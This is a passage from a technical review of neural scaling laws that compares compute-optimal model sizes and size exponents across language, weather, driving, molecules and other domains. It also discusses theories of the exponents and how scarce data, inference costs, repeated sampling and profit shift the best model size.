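Results for molecules are harder to use. In *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained 300 models on molecules written as strings of characters, in five notations, but the paper gives inconsistent estimates of the optimum. The fitted values of α and β imply size exponents between 0.86 and 0.96, the listed ratios of tokens to parameters imply 0.39 to 0.84, and a separate summary of those ratios implies 0.59 to 0.64. For one notation, SAFE, the best ratio rises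 with compute in one part of the paper and falls in another. Some fitted values of α are also very small. At the lowest, 0.017, doubling the model shrinks the size penalty by about 1%, which makes the penalty very hard to distinguish from irreducible loss.

Models of proteins and DNA may pose similar problems. Xu and colleagues cite researchers who found that larger models of biological sequences were not reliably better, and who attributed this to redundant data and changes in the data's composition.

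The table compares these studies with the language models in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*. The driving figure uses the factor of 50, and the molecule figures use the listed ratios at a budget slightly larger than 10^19 FLOPs. The other optimal sizes are calculated at 10^19 FLOPs from each study's fitted law.

| Domain | Sizes tested | Compute (FLOPs) | Size exponent | Best size at 10^19 FLOPs | Data per parameter |
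|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 50 million to 7 billion | 5 × 10^18 to 2 × 10^21 | 0.53 | 310 million | 13 to 17 tokens |
| Driving | 0.9 to 118 million | about 10^18 to over 10^20 | 0.63 | about 5 million | roughly 15,000 motion tokens |
| Weather | 0.7 to 457 million | 6 × 10^16 to 6 × 10^19 | 0.58 | 52 million | about 600 map patches |
| Molecules | 1 to 650 million | 6 × 10^14 to 1.2 × 10^19 | 0.39 to 0.96 | 50 to 380 million | 13 to 706 tokens |

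The exponents for language, weather and driving lie within 0.1 of each other, while the best sizes differ by a factor of about 60.

### A token is not a fixed amount of data

The last column of the table doesn't rank the fields, because its units differ. In the weather study, the best model trains on about 600 map patches per parameter, where a patch is a square of 4 × 4 grid points. That is one snapshot per hundred parameters if we count whole snapshots, as Subramanian and colleagues do, or about 700,000 values per parameter if we count individual values of temperature, wind and so on. So weather needs either far less data per parameter than language or far more, depending on the unit.

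Tokens are an unreliable unit of data even within text. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* used models that group bytes into tokens, and varied the average token length from 1 to 12 bytes. At a fixed budget of 10^20 FLOPs, the best amount of training data stayed close to 60 bytes per parameter at every token length, but fell from about 60 tokens per parameter to 5 as the tokens got longer. The familiar rule of 20 tokens per parameter therefore applies only to tokens of roughly the usual length.

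The loss law explains why the ratio of the best model size to the amount of data is steadier when data is measured in bytes. With longer tokens, the model uses fewer operations per byte. At a size exponent near 0.5, this raises the best model size and the best number of bytes by about the same factor, so their ratio barely changes.

Bytes still aren't a common unit for comparing fields. Neighbouring points on a weather map have nearly the same temperature, so most of those 700,000 values add little information beyond the others. A byte of text usually carries much more.

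Xu and colleagues compared five notations for describing molecules from the same databases. At their largest budget, the best model had about 380 million parameters and 13 training tokens per parameter in one notation, and about 50 million parameters and 706 tokens per parameter in another. Contradictions in the paper make the exact figures doubtful. But if a difference of this kind is real, the complexity of chemistry can't explain it, because the subject matter was the same in every notation.

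### Compute per parameter

Comparing best sizes at equal compute avoids the need for a unit of data, but the result still depends on how much compute each parameter uses. Subramanian and colleagues changed the size of the map patches while keeping the compute per training step nearly constant. Smaller patches mean more tokens per map, so each parameter does more work and the model has to be smaller. These were the best models after 20,000 steps:

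| Patch size (grid points) | Parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 32 million | 0.0083 |
| 4 × 4 | 158 million | 0.0074 |
| 8 × 8 | 638 million | 0.0081 |

On the same domain, data and budget, the largest model had 20 times as many parameters as the smallest, and their losses differed by less than 3%. Subramanian and colleagues used 4 × 4 patches for all their scaling experiments, and a different choice could have moved the whole line up or down.

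GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, shows the same effect between designs. It has 37 million parameters and passes information along a graph, using about six times as much compute per parameter as the transformers with 4 × 4 patches. A transformer with 204 million parameters matched its accuracy with less than a tenth of its training compute. An estimate of the model size needed for weather forecasting would therefore be less than a fifth as large if it were based on GraphCast rather than on the transformer.

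### The choice of score

The best model size also depends on how performance is measured. Baniodeh and colleagues repeated their analysis using the distance between the predicted and actual paths instead of the loss. At small budgets, the best models by this measure tended to be smaller, but at larger budgets the two measures agreed. In weather forecasting, however, giving some variables more weight in the final stage of training barely changed the size exponent, from 0.584 to 0.589.

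The difference can be much larger when even a small model can get close to the maximum score. A common test of a molecule model is the share of its outputs that are valid molecules. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a 1-million-parameter model reached 94% after one pass through 100 million tokens. A larger model could improve that score very little, although the loss continued to fall as models and data grew.

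Returns can also differ between the outputs of a single model. In Subramanian and colleagues' weather models, the error in pressure fell about twice as fast with compute, on a logarithmic scale, as the error in humidity. They think this may be because pressure varies smoothly across the map while moisture has fine detail, but they did not test that explanation.

*Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang, 2026) examined how returns to compute change with forecast length. The study used the same design and fed each six-hour prediction back into the model to forecast ten days ahead. Additional compute reduced the error less for longer forecasts. If complexity means how far ahead a model must predict, more complex forecasts have lower returns to compute. Smaller models are not necessarily optimal for longer forecasts, however, because weather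 is chaotic and the lower returns may come from irreducible error. The paper did not estimate a separate size exponent for each forecast length.

Most of these models learn to predict the next token or the next state of the atmosphere, but diffusion models learn to recover data from copies with added noise. Subramanian and colleagues caution that weather models trained this way may scale differently. A model trained to minimize average squared error can blur details it cannot predict, whereas a diffusion model has to produce realistic ones, which may require more parameters. The best size could therefore differ between a diffusion model and a next-token model trained on the same data.

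### Disagreement within one field

Results can vary a lot even within one field. In particle physics, two fits to particle-jet models, both earlier than the pretraining experiment of Uslu and colleagues, gave α = 0.44 with β = 0.22, and α = 0.68 with β = 0.07. These imply size exponents of about 0.33 and 0.09. With a hundred times the compute, the optimal model would be 4.6 times larger according to the first fit and 1.5 times larger according to the second.

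The lowest exponent deserves particular caution because, with β at 0.07, doubling the data shrinks the data penalty by only 5%. In a fit, such a flat penalty is easily confused with irreducible loss, as is the nearly flat size penalty for molecules. Even excluding that exponent, the gap between 0.33 and the 0.52 that Uslu and colleagues found without pretraining is wider than the spread across language, weather and driving. A size exponent from a single study may therefore depend as much on the task, network and fitting method as on the field.

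## Does the domain change the scaling exponent or only the coefficient?

The ratio between two domains' optimal model sizes stays constant as compute grows if only their coefficients differ, but it changes if their exponents differ. Suppose that at 10^18 FLOPs the best model for some domain is ten times smaller than the best language model. If both domains have a size exponent of 0.5, it will still be ten times smaller at 10^24 FLOPs. If the other domain's exponent is 0.4, its best model will be 40 times smaller, and if the exponent is 0.6, 2.5 times smaller.

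Most measurements cover only two or three powers of ten in compute, which is too little to tell whether the domain changes the exponent or only the coefficient. Theories of why loss follows a power law don't yet answer the question either, because the exponents come from the data in some theories but not in others.

### Exponents from the shape of the data

One family of theories starts from intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which data vary once a network has discarded what is irrelevant to its task. Photographs of a toy on a turntable may have a million pixels each, but if only the angle changes, they lie along a one-dimensional curve.

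Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derived the loss exponent from the difficulty of approximating a function on such a surface. Take a smooth function of d numbers, each between 0 and 1. Cut the d-dimensional cube of inputs into small cubes with side s, and give the model a fixed number of parameters for each one. The number of parameters then grows as

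N ∝ s^(−d)

If the model predicts one constant value in each small cube, its error is proportional to s. Many networks do better because they produce functions made of straight pieces. A straight piece can match the slope of the target and misses only its curvature, so the error is proportional to s². The loss is the squared error, or, for probabilities, a measure that behaves like the squared error when errors are small. It is therefore proportional to s⁴, and since s ∝ N^(−1/d),

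reducible loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

Halving the side of the cubes divides the loss by 16 but multiplies the number of parameters needed by 2^d, which is 16 at d = 4 and about a million at d = 20.

To test this, Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 relevant inputs. They estimated d separately, from the distances between neighbouring data points in the trained networks' activations, and found that α was close to 4/d. One teacher had nine inputs, but its output was the sum of a function of three inputs and a function of the other six. The exponent matched the six-input function. A network can learn the two functions separately, so the exponent depends on how many inputs interact rather than on the total number.

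Language fits the 4/d prediction less well. The α of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan found a dimension of at least 90 inside a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters. They point out that 4/d is strictly a lower bound on α, since a target with a simple structure can be easier to learn than its dimension suggests. The value of 0.076 also came from a law without an irreducible loss term. The refitted Chinchilla law includes one, and its α of 0.348 widens the gap by implying a dimension of only about 11. Sharma and Kaplan's method of estimating dimension is also unreliable above about 20.

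### Why slow returns need not mean small models

The best model size depends on returns to data as well as returns to size. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) applied the same geometry to data. If D examples lie scattered over a d-dimensional surface, the distance from a new point to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d), just as the side of a small cube shrinks as N^(−1/d). In the paper's own teacher experiments, α and β were both close to 4/d. For linear models, which predict with a weighted sum of fixed features, the paper derived α = β from how variance is spread across the directions of the data.

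If α and β are equal, the size exponent β/(α+β) is 0.5, however small they are. For example, both are 0.5 in a domain with d = 8 and 0.1 in a domain with d = 40. Using a hundred times the compute removes more than two-thirds of the reducible loss in the first domain and only a fifth in the second, but the optimal model becomes ten times larger in both. So a domain can be complex, with a high intrinsic dimension and slow returns, without having a smaller optimal model.

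Slow returns make the coefficient more sensitive to B. With equal exponents, doubling B shrinks the best model by a factor of 2^(1/(2α)), which is 2 in the first domain and 32 in the second.

The equality applies when one resource is so plentiful that the loss depends on how finely the other lets the model resolve the data. Bahri and colleagues call this resolution-limited scaling. In what they call variance-limited scaling, one resource stays fixed while the other grows far beyond it. The loss then approaches a floor determined by the fixed resource, and the gap above that floor shrinks in proportion to 1/D or one over the network's width, whatever the domain. Each kind of scaling can occur with data or with model size, which makes four regimes. An experiment with badly unbalanced runs could measure the universal exponent of 1 instead of the domain's own.

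Bahri and colleagues also altered the domain itself. Merging the 100 classes of a standard image collection into fewer, broader ones left the returns to data, β, the same, but adding random noise to the images changed β a great deal. They measured only β in these tests, so α may have changed too, leaving the size exponent the same.

Based on this theory, Hilton and colleagues conjectured that the size exponent would be about 0.5 in every domain if researchers measured it with well-tuned training and enough repetitions. In their experiments, α and β tended to be more similar between the easy and hard modes of a game than between two different games, which they attributed to the images the modes share. This agrees with the image experiments, where the inputs mattered but the number of classes didn't.

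### Skills in order of frequency

A network may have to learn many separate things instead of one smooth function. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that knowledge comes in indivisible units, such as a fact or a simple algorithm, and that models learn the most frequently useful units first. If the k-th unit is useful with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+α)), a model that has learned the first n units still fails on a share of cases proportional to n^(−α).

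If every unit takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the loss falls as N^(−α). The model must also see a unit some minimum number of times to learn it. With D examples, it sees only the first D^(1/(1+α)) units or so often enough, which makes the returns to data lower than the returns to size:

β = α/(1+α)

Putting this into the formula for the size exponent gives

a = 1/(2+α)

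*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that such derivations don't determine how the limits on size and data combine. But the size exponent is the same whether the two penalties are added together or the tighter limit alone sets the loss.

The exponent is just under 0.5 when α is small and falls to a third when α is 1. A small α means a long tail of rare skills. So if a complex domain is one with many rare skills, its returns are slower but its optimal model size grows faster with compute, the reverse of the 2021 suggestion. Domains can also differ in how many parameters or examples each skill requires, but that changes only the coefficient.

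Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, each one quite suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly. But the loss fell faster than predicted. With α set to 0.4, it scaled as the number of steps to the power −0.45 instead of −0.29, which would raise the size exponent from 0.42 to 0.53. The theory assumes that a skill half as common takes twice as long to learn. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), this makes sense only for plain stochastic gradient descent, but Michaud and colleagues used Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter.

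Measurements on real data don't decide the matter either. Michaud and colleagues noted that the published Chinchilla exponents were slightly closer to their formula than to α = β. The refitted exponents are closer to α = β, since the formula predicts a β of 0.26 from the fitted α of 0.348, and the fitted β is 0.37. Michaud and colleagues also found that β was mostly smaller than α in older measurements by Rosenfeld and colleagues, but Sharma and Kaplan cited the same study as evidence that β is usually slightly larger.

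*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) connects the two pictures through percolation theory, which studies when random links join scattered points into one mass. Above a critical density of links, the data form a connected surface with an intrinsic dimension. Below it, they can break up into clusters whose sizes follow a power law, and these clusters correspond to separate skills. If this is right, the size exponent could differ between domains, at 0.5 where the data are connected and lower where they are not.

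### Complex inputs and complex targets

A domain's inputs can be complex while the thing to predict is simple, or the other way round. *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (Paquette, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) separates the two in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. The inputs consist of many features ranked by strength. The j-th feature has a typical size of j^(−u), so a small u means that many features have similar strength. The target is a weighted sum of the features, with weights that fall as j^(−v), so it depends on many weak features when v is small. The learner receives N random mixtures of the features and trains on a stream of fresh examples.

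The size exponent depends on both numbers:

| Inputs | Target | Size exponent |
|---|---|---|
| u above 0.5 | v below 0.5 | 1/(1+2u), below 0.5 |
| u above 0.5 | v between 0.5 and u | v/(u+v), below 0.5 |
| u above 0.5 | v above u | 0.5 |
| u between 0.29 and 0.5 | v above 0.5 | 0.5 |
| u below 0.29 | v above 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| u below 0.5 | v below 0.5, with u + v above 0.5 | 0.5 |

At u = 1, for example, the exponent is 0.33 for v = 0.3, 0.43 for v = 0.75, and 0.5 for any v above 1. The low value arises because training a model with N parameters to its limit takes compute proportional to N^(1+2u). Such a model can capture roughly the N strongest features. The weakest of these has a variance of about N^(−2u), so gradient descent needs about N^(2u) steps to learn it.

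In this theory, a complex target lowers the size exponent because learning faint features takes so many steps. The 2021 suggestion would require such a decrease. Complex inputs raise the exponent to 0.5 or slightly above. If a domain has both a complex target and complex inputs, the exponent could rise or fall.

Where the noise of stochastic gradient descent controls the trade-off, Paquette and colleagues expect that another training algorithm could change the exponent. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026) works out the optimum for an algorithm that uses only the signs of the gradients, and finds that the best learning rate must also change with model size. Paquette and colleagues also warn that the exponents in their model were still drifting towards their final values after a day of computation on one high-end chip. Real networks are far more complicated, so exponents measured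 in small experiments on them could easily be misleading for the same reason.

In a second theory, complexity changes the coefficient. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2022) stud ​ied labels generated by an infinitely wide network, with an adjustable number of hidden units that a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. For large compute budgets, the optimal model size grew in proportion to the amount of data, so the size exponent was 0.5. But when the learner needed more hidden units, or the inputs had more dimensions, a larger share of the compute had to go into parameters, so a domain that is more complex in this sense has a larger optimal model. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) again found proportional growth, up to logarithmic factors. The 2022 analysis assumes a learner that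 makes perfect use of its data, so it leaves out the slow learning of faint features that lowers the exponent in the work of Paquette and colleagues.

### The case for fixed exponents

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents of current language models hardly depend on the data. They write the reducible loss as a sum of three terms:

c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

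Here τ is training time weighted by the learning rate, m is the width of the network, and ℓ is the number of layers. Each term has its own mechanism:

- **Training time.** Softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, becomes strongly nonlinear when one answer is nearly certain. The gradients then fade as training goes on, and the loss falls as the cube root of time for any sharply peaked target.
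- **Width.** A model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions, so the representations overlap and interfere. The resulting error is proportional to 1/m.
- **Depth.** Successive layers make similar small corrections, and their errors average out in proportion to 1/ℓ.

A transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters. The best shape keeps width and depth in a constant proportion, so N grows as m³, and the width and depth terms together shrink as N^(−1/3). When a model sees each token only once and its training settings suit the length of the run, D is roughly proportional to τ. The result is the familiar loss law with α and β both equal to 1/3. Writing c_N and c_D for its coefficients A and B, the best size grows as C^(1/2) and

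D/N = (c_D/c_N)³

The domain can then change only the coefficients, but their effect is cubed, so doubling c_D multiplies the optimal amount of data per parameter by eight.

Liu and Gore fitted their law to three sets of language models: Pythia, a family of eight open models with up to 12 billion parameters, the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, and 404 runs from a project called Farseer. As a check, they also let the exponents vary:

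| Models | Exponents when free to vary | Growth of the best size | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | time 0.31 to 0.37 | not measured | 60 ± 38 |
| Chinchilla | data 0.34, width 0.87, depth 0.97 | C^0.51 | 24 or 36 |
| Farseer | data 0.35, size 0.30 | C^0.52 | 21 |

The agreement is good, but the free size exponent for Farseer is about three standard errors below 1/3. The coefficients are much less certain. For the same Chinchilla runs, fitting width and depth separately gives a ratio of 36, while the constants from fitting the total size imply 24. The two estimates of c_N differ by only 14%, but cubing them increases the difference to a factor of 1.5.

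The choice of data may also have favored the theory. Liu and Gore dropped 10 of the 245 Chinchilla runs and 80 of the Farseer runs as undertrained. They chose the numbers that minimized the uncertainty of a fit that already assumed the fixed exponents, and they used the same reduced sets for the fits with free exponents.

Liu and Gore present the idea as a hypothesis that needs more testing. For comparing domains, its main weakness is that all three sets consist of language models. The argument about softmax applies to sharply peaked predictions, and it doesn't obviously cover a weather model that minimizes squared error. Liu and Gore also suggest that the rival theories may describe different stages of training. On this view, the exponents depend on the data while a model's predictions are still spread over many options, and settle near 1/3 once the predictions sharpen. If so, the small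 models and short runs common outside language could show data-dependent exponents that would disappear at larger scale.

### Exponents that change with the architecture

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) showed that the overall rate of improvement isn't fixed even for language. The paper compared a standard transformer with one that becomes deeper partway through training by copying its middle layers. To reach the same loss, the standard design needed 1.30 times as much compute at 10^18 FLOPs and 1.55 times as much at 10^20. A growing model with 7.4 billion parameters, trained with eight times the largest compute budget in the fit, did slightly better than the trend predicted. A simpler change, which rescales the signal between groups of layers and adds back an early representation of the text, had an advantage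 over the standard design that grew from 1.12 to 1.25 times over the same range.

The exponent of loss against compute therefore rose, but the exponent of optimal model size apparently did not. Chen and colleagues measured the best number of tokens per parameter at five compute budgets and found that it didn't drift with compute for any design. The ratio was about 5 for the standard transformer and 7 to 8 for the growing ones. A constant ratio means a size exponent of 0.5, and the exponent stays at that value if α and β rise in proportion. Liu and Gore allow for better exponents in other classes of models, so the result limits their hypothesis but doesn't refute it.

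The improvement also depended on careful tuning. The design with the simpler change lost its advantage in the exponent when Chen and colleagues trained it with the standard transformer's settings.

### Which measured differences are real?

Small errors can produce a misleading size exponent. Over a hundredfold increase in compute, the best model grows only 1.6 times as much with an exponent of 0.6 as with 0.5. If α and β are both 1/3, a model 1.6 times too large or too small has a reducible loss just 1.2% above the minimum. A slightly unsuitable learning rate at one end of the range could shift the apparent optimum by a factor of 1.6.

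Such faults can make the estimated exponent too high or too low. The early estimate of 0.73 for language proved too high, so the similar values for images, video and maths from the same period are weak evidence against 0.5. The high values for Dota 2 and the digit game are also weak evidence. Hilton and colleagues say that these exponents depend crucially on tuning, especially of the learning rate, but for most experiments they tuned it at one network size and used a rule of thumb for the other sizes.

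Training settings that hurt the largest models lower the measured exponent, because smaller models then outperform them at compute budgets where the largest should do best. Pandey's use of a single learning rate may have contributed in this way to the exponent of 0.20 for the least compressible grammar. Stopping training too early, as Neumann and Gros did for Oware, can also distort the exponent.

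Several of the remaining exponents differ from 0.5 by less than 0.1: driving (about 0.59 after correcting for compute per parameter), weather (0.58), and the two video games that Zheng and colleagues studied (0.44 and 0.43).

The results for code and particle jets are harder to explain away. But Luo, Zheng and colleagues tested their exponent of 0.38 for code at only one larger budget. That test can't distinguish a lower exponent from a lower coefficient, because a law that made the best code model a third the size of the best text model at every budget would also have passed it.

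For jets, the drop from 0.52 to 0.22 after varied pretraining is the clearest sign that the balance between α and β can change, though the drop came from the pretraining and the final task stayed the same.

The evidence that the coefficient differs between domains is much stronger. Tuning errors of the usual size can't produce the fiftyfold gap between driving and language, even if compute per parameter and overlapping examples account for part of it. For a domain that nobody has measured, 0.5 is the most reasonable size exponent to assume, and 0.4 to 0.6 is a plausible range. An experiment spanning more compute could narrow that range. Over six powers of ten in compute, exponents of 0.5 and 0.6 give optimal model sizes that differ by a factor of four. Training the wrong size would raise the reducible loss by about 11%, which is large enough to distinguish from small tuning errors.

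## When do data supply, running costs and speed limits set model size?

The compute-optimal size is the best choice only when training compute is the main constraint. Many developers are limited more by a shortage of training examples, the cost of running a heavily used model, or the need to respond within a fraction of a second. Heavy use and speed limits lead developers to choose smaller models, while a shortage of data can favor either smaller or larger ones.

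### Too few examples

Suppose a field has 1 billion tokens of data and follows the loss law for language. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, that is the best amount of data for a model with 38 million parameters. With a hundred times the compute and plentiful fresh data, the best model would have about 400 million parameters. If the developer still had only 1 billion tokens and the model saw each of them once, all the extra compute would have to go into model size, giving 3.8 billion parameters.

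At equal compute, a data shortage makes the best model larger. But each added parameter helps less, because the data penalty stays at 1.06 however large the model is. A developer who thinks the remaining gain isn't worth the money will train a smaller model than in a field with plenty of data. Small models in data-poor fields therefore suggest that developers had little compute or chose not to use all the compute they had.

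The developer can also train on the same examples again. In 2023, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* used about 400 training runs to estimate how much this helps. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens. Later passes help less. According to the fitted law, 16 passes help about as much as a single pass over 10.5 times as much data, and no number of passes helps more than a single pass over 16 times as much.

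In the same law, parameters beyond the usual optimum lost value even faster than repeated tokens, so the advice was to train smaller models for more passes over the data. One large test supported this: with 25 billion different tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOPs, a model with 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla-optimal one reached a lower loss.

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) traced this advice to a poor fit. The 2023 paper had taken its basic constants from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, and these constants explained only 71% of the variation in its own single-pass runs. Refitted constants explained 99%. With them, extra parameters no longer lost value rapidly, and the same law favoured larger models with fewer passes over the data.

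Lovelace and colleagues then trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters and added a penalty for overfitting, which happens when a model memorizes its training examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. The penalty grows roughly as the number of repeats to the power 1.68 and as model size to the power 1.35, so repetition increases it faster than model size does. Doubling the model and cutting training from 16 passes over the data (15 repeats) to 8 (7 repeats) uses the same compute and lowers the penalty by almost 30%.

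Lovelace and colleagues tested three laws by training the model that each one recommended. With 500 million different tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOPs, the Chinchilla law gave 700 million parameters and 10 passes, and the new law gave 2.2 billion and 3 passes. The larger model had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) of 17.7, against 20.4 for the smaller one. The new law also did better at the other two budgets. However, they used one learning rate for every model size, which may have put some sizes at a disadvantage, and their budgets were hundreds of times smaller than in the 2023 test in which the smaller model did better.

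### Strong regularization removes the cap

Whether larger models still help when data is scarce depends on how developers prevent overfitting. They usually use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so the model keeps only patterns that the data repeatedly reinforce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) fixed the data at 200 million tokens and set no limit on compute. With the standard weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of passes through the data for each size.

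With weight decay about 30 times stronger, the cap disappeared. The loss fell with every increase in size up to 1.4 billion parameters, 140 times the usual size for so little data. It followed the law

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions. The best size is now infinite, but by this law a model with 1 billion parameters is already within 0.05 of the best loss that any size could reach. So there is still a practical limit, set by what the developer is willing to pay for the last small gains.

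Spare compute can also go into several small models instead of one large one. Kim and colleagues trained several models of 300 million parameters separately and averaged their predictions. Three together did better than the regularized recipe could with a single model of any size. They then trained one model of 300 million parameters on a mixture of the original data and text generated by eight such models, and it kept 83% of the eight models' advantage. A field with little data could therefore use a lot of compute in training and still end up with a small model.

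At a fixed compute budget, strong weight decay can even make the best model smaller, because it makes repetition less harmful. These are the models that Lovelace and colleagues' laws recommended for 250 million different tokens:

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Weight decay | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^18 | 0.1 | 700 million | 5 | 22.9 |
| 5 × 10^18 | 1.0 | 550 million | 6 | 21.7 |
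| 1 × 10^19 | 0.1 | 3 billion | 2 | 23.1 |
| 1 × 10^19 | 1.0 | 1 billion | 6 | 20.3 |

With ordinary weight decay, doubling the compute made the model slightly worse. At the higher budget, the fitted laws for fresh data give best sizes of about 420 million parameters with ordinary weight decay and 720 million with strong weight decay. The data shortage therefore made the recommended model about seven times larger with ordinary decay, but only about one and a half times larger with strong decay.

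More data also helps large models more than small ones when data is scarce. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* compared models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million unique tokens, all with strong weight decay. Reducing the data raised the loss more for larger models, whereas the additive loss law predicts the same increase at every model size. Training on extra copies of the text with random tokens hidden helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much data, and it also helped the larger models most.

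All these experiments used far less text than commercial language models are trained on. The remedy also may not work in other fields, since stronger measures against overfitting failed in Subramanian and colleagues' weather models.

### The cost of answering queries

Each token that a trained model reads or writes costs about 2N operations, a third as much as a token of training, but a popular model can process far more tokens after training than during it. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added this cost to the Chinchilla calculation. If users will send and receive Q tokens over the model's lifetime, the developer should choose the N and D that reach the desired loss with the smallest total

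6ND + 2NQ

They solved this numerically. Setting the slope to zero while holding the loss fixed gives a balance much like the earlier one:

αA/N^α = (1 + Q/(3D))·βB/D^β

The new factor is total compute divided by training compute. It is 1 when nobody uses the model and 2 when use takes as much compute as training. As it grows, the size penalty should grow relative to the data penalty, so the best model is smaller and trains on more data. In reinforcement learning, an environment that takes a lot of compute to run has the opposite effect.

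Take the 73-billion-parameter model that was optimal for 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs, and suppose its users will need 12.5 trillion tokens. With the refitted constants, a smaller model can reach the same loss for about a third less compute in total:

| | Least training compute | Least total compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 73 billion | 33 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.3 trillion | 4.2 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 18 | 127 |
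| Training compute (FLOPs) | 5.9 × 10^23 | 8.2 × 10^23 |
| Compute for users (FLOPs) | 1.8 × 10^24 | 8.2 × 10^23 |
| Total (FLOPs) | 2.4 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 |

Under the loss law, a model smaller than about 11 billion parameters can't reach this loss, because its size penalty alone would be too large. Running costs can therefore shrink a model of given quality by a factor of about seven at most, however heavily it is used, and getting close to that limit takes enormous amounts of data.

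Sardana and colleagues used the original Chinchilla constants and found similar savings. A developer who expects 10 trillion tokens of use could match the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model by training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data, which would reduce total compute by 28%.

The case for small models is stronger when measured in money than in operations. A model writes its output one token at a time, which can leave the chip working at about 1% of its peak speed, compared with 40 to 60% during training. Among models of equal quality, for 2 trillion tokens of use, a compute-optimal model with 70 billion parameters takes only 1.3% more operations than the one that needs the fewest, but costs 36% more than the cheapest.

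The calculation assumes that longer training keeps helping. To test this, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models on 10 to 1,000 tokens per parameter, and the smallest on up to 10,000. The loss kept falling, but more slowly than a law fitted to ordinary runs predicts. The best model for heavy use is therefore probably somewhat larger than these formulas imply. The developer also has to guess demand before training begins.

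### Many attempts at each question

Some systems generate many answers to one question and keep a correct one. Small models have an extra advantage in these systems because they can make more attempts with the same compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) adds to the loss law a third penalty that shrinks as the number of attempts grows. If compute per question is fixed, the number of attempts is inversely proportional to model size N, so this penalty rises with N.

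One study compared models of up to 901 million parameters, all trained with the same compute. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model could make about 27 attempts and found the answer in 49.9% of cases. The best model trained on a normal amount of data had 455 million parameters, could make only two attempts, and found the answer in 27.3% of cases. Small models did best on all eight tests. They still did best after further training on three of the tasks, although the best size was then not as small.

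This measure counts a question as solved if any attempt is right. It suits problems where a program can check the answer, such as code with tests, but without a reliable check the user can't tell which of the 27 answers to accept. On several of the tests even the winner solved less than 2% of the questions, so the advantage may differ for models that people would use.

### Profit instead of a fixed budget

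The calculations above take the target quality or the training budget as given, but a company can choose both. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, ask what a company would choose if it only wanted to maximize profit. They assume that the company has a monopoly, that training data is free, and that each customer starts paying once the model is good enough for their needs. The company can charge more per token for a better model, but the gain from each further improvement usually diminishes. Quality equals the smaller of two terms, one that rises with parameters and one that rises with data, so adding only parameters or only data eventually stops improving it.

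When compute is the limit, the theory predicts that better hardware raises spending. In the default case, where the price customers will pay grows as the logarithm of quality, the best N and D each grow at most in proportion to hardware efficiency, the number of operations a dollar buys. If efficiency doubles, the company at most doubles both, which takes four times the compute and twice the spending on training. In the most favourable case, where the price rises in proportion to quality, spending can grow as hardware efficiency to the power 1.86.

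When data is the limit, the prediction reverses. The amount of data, D, fixes the best model size, so better hardware lets the company train the same model for less money. Spending is proportional to D²/E, where E is now the number of operations per dollar. This assumes that extra parameters are worthless without extra data, which the experiments with strong weight decay contradict. The same assumption fixes the ratio of data to parameters, so the theory can't reproduce Sardana and colleagues' recommendation to train a smaller model and compensate with more data.

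Hao and Merrill conclude that training compute, which grows about fivefold a year, is growing too fast to be profitable in their default case, where the upper limit is 4.1-fold. But that limit applies to dollars spent, not to operations. By their figure, operations per dollar grow 1.37-fold a year, so spending grows only about 3.65-fold, which is below the limit. This doesn't prove that the spending is profitable, because the theory gives only an upper limit on profitable growth.

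### A robot arm with 50 milliseconds per action

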